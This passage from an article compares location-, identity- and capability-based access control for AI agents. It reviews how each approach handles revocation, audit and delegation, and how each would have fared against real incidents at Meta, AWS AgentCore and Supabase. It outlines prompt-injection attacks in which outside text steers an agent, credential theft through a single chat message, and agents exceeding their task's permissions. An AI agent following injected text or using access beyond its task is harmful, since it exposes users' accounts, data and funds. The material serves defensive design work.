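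Two of the researchers independently rated how well ten families of mechanisms meet these requirements. They disagreed at first on nine of the 70 ratings. The results support combining identity with capabilities, because each is strong where the other is weak. SPIFFE and related standards for naming software do well on attribution and duration but contribute nothing to attenuation. Capabilities get the highest possible rating for attenuation but no credit for attribution, audit or limited duration. The duration rating looks wrong, since the review itself describes adding a time limit to a macaroon.

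Surapani and colleagues also applied the requirements to three set-ups: MCP with OAuth, the managed platform Amazon Bedrock Agents, and an illustrative workflow between two companies. All three lack attenuation and aggregation bounds. The review attributes this to their components passing along credentials but no description of the task. In Bedrock Agents, for instance, an agent calls a second one using permissions attached to its role, not a narrower set based on what the user asked for. The finance agent in the invoice example could misuse its permissions for much the same reason.

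According to the review, the main gaps are run-time enforcement and limits on aggregation. Enforcement is easier to address. Several research systems already check each call before it happens, but no standard specifies where the check belongs or ensures that every call is checked.

No family of mechanisms gets more than a partial rating for aggregation bounds. An assistant that may read invoices, calendars and staff messages might work out that the company is about to drop a supplier, even if no single document mentions it. Each read is permitted, so checking one call at a time reveals nothing wrong. Repeated actions cause a related problem, because a ceiling on each payment doesn't limit the total of a hundred payments. A capability that works only a few times, as in AgentCap, can limit the payments, but not what an agent infers from documents it has already read.

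### Comparing the approaches

| | Location | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system trusts | The network or machine that sends a request | The account or role, and sometimes the user behind it | A reference that grants particular rights |
| Excess reach | Every service on the network that checks nothing else | Whatever the account permits beyond the task | Small if each task gets its own capabilities |
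| Pattern A: a user borrows a stronger agent's permissions | Not stopped | Stopped if the service also checks the user | Stopped if the agent uses only capabilities that came with the request |
| Pattern B: an outsider's text steers the agent | Not stopped | Stopped only if the user or agent lacks permission | Stopped if the action needs a capability outside the task |
| Pattern C: a second agent loses the original limits | Not stopped | Partly stopped if the user's identity reaches the second agent | Stopped if the second agent requires a capability from the first |
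| Revocation | Block or move the machine | Disable the account or token, or wait for the token to expire | End one task's access, if the designers planned for it |
| Audit | Shows a machine | Shows an account, and the user if the system passes that on | Can show who delegated what, but makes it hard to list everyone with access |
| Effort to adopt | Low, because most companies already have it | Moderate, with a narrow role for each agent and changes at each service | High, because tools have to accept capabilities and someone has to define them for each task |

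Surapani and colleagues propose a test of how the approaches handle revocation. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but cancels the task after 45 minutes, and the agent tries another query at minute 50. With an ordinary one-hour token, the query may still succeed. Disabling the agent's account would stop the query but might also interrupt the agent's other work, whereas revoking a capability can end just the cancelled task.

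Audit seems weak in practice even where companies use identities. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited in the review, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. Surapani and colleagues treat such survey figures as indicative because the organisations behind them may have a commercial interest.

Capabilities are also hard to adopt because the operators of tools have to build the checks, while the companies that use the agents get most of the benefit. Surapani and colleagues compare this to the slow spread of email authentication. They also warn that developers will avoid an approved system if it is harder to use than an unapproved one, which leaves the company with agents it doesn't know about.

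Speed is probably a smaller obstacle than the review suggests. The review estimates that a full policy decision could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but the permission checks in DelegateGuard and AgentCap took well under one millisecond, not counting work such as labelling data.

For one agent with a fixed set of tools inside one company, Surapani and colleagues would start with identity and run-time checks, treat auditing as important for compliance, and add the other requirements as the system grows. This order is sensible for most internal tools. But an agent that reads email from strangers and can spend money needs narrow, task-specific permissions from the start, even if the rest of the system is simple.

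### Would another approach have prevented the known cases?

Nobody has rerun the attacks on Meta's assistant, AgentCore or Supabase under a different design, so these answers are inferences from how each attack worked. The three cases also favour identity checks, because each system either failed to verify the requester or used an account with far more access than its task needed. The GitHub demonstration would be a harder test of those checks, since the user was entitled to do everything the agent did.

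Meta's system failed to check identity. Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, reports that email verification failed during the password reset. Location checks didn't make up for this, because the attackers used a VPN. Capabilities alone wouldn't have helped either. A password reset link already works much like a capability, since whoever holds it can take over the account, and Meta's system sent it to the wrong person. Meta later removed the code that let the assistant reset accounts, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* (2026).

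AgentCorruption began with the metadata service's location check. AWS could have prevented most of the harm that followed by narrowing the default role, an identity-based fix that required no new design. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* lists what that role allowed, including deleting other agents' private conversations and tampering with their chat history. Cornelißen considers only the first step, getting the credentials with one sentence in a chat, to be new and describes the rest as a pattern cloud teams have known for years. A capability design could have gone further by giving the agent references only to its own log and memory, so stolen credentials would have given access to nothing else.

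In the Supabase demonstration, either the support worker's role or a capability limited to the tickets would have protected the integration tokens. The role would have been easier to set up because Supabase's database already supported it. But the capability could have been narrower, giving the agent access to only one ticket at a time so that it couldn't copy another customer's messages into the attacker's ticket. Because the developer had asked for the latest tickets, the system would then have had to start a separate agent for each ticket and combine their answers without letting any agent write to another customer's ticket.
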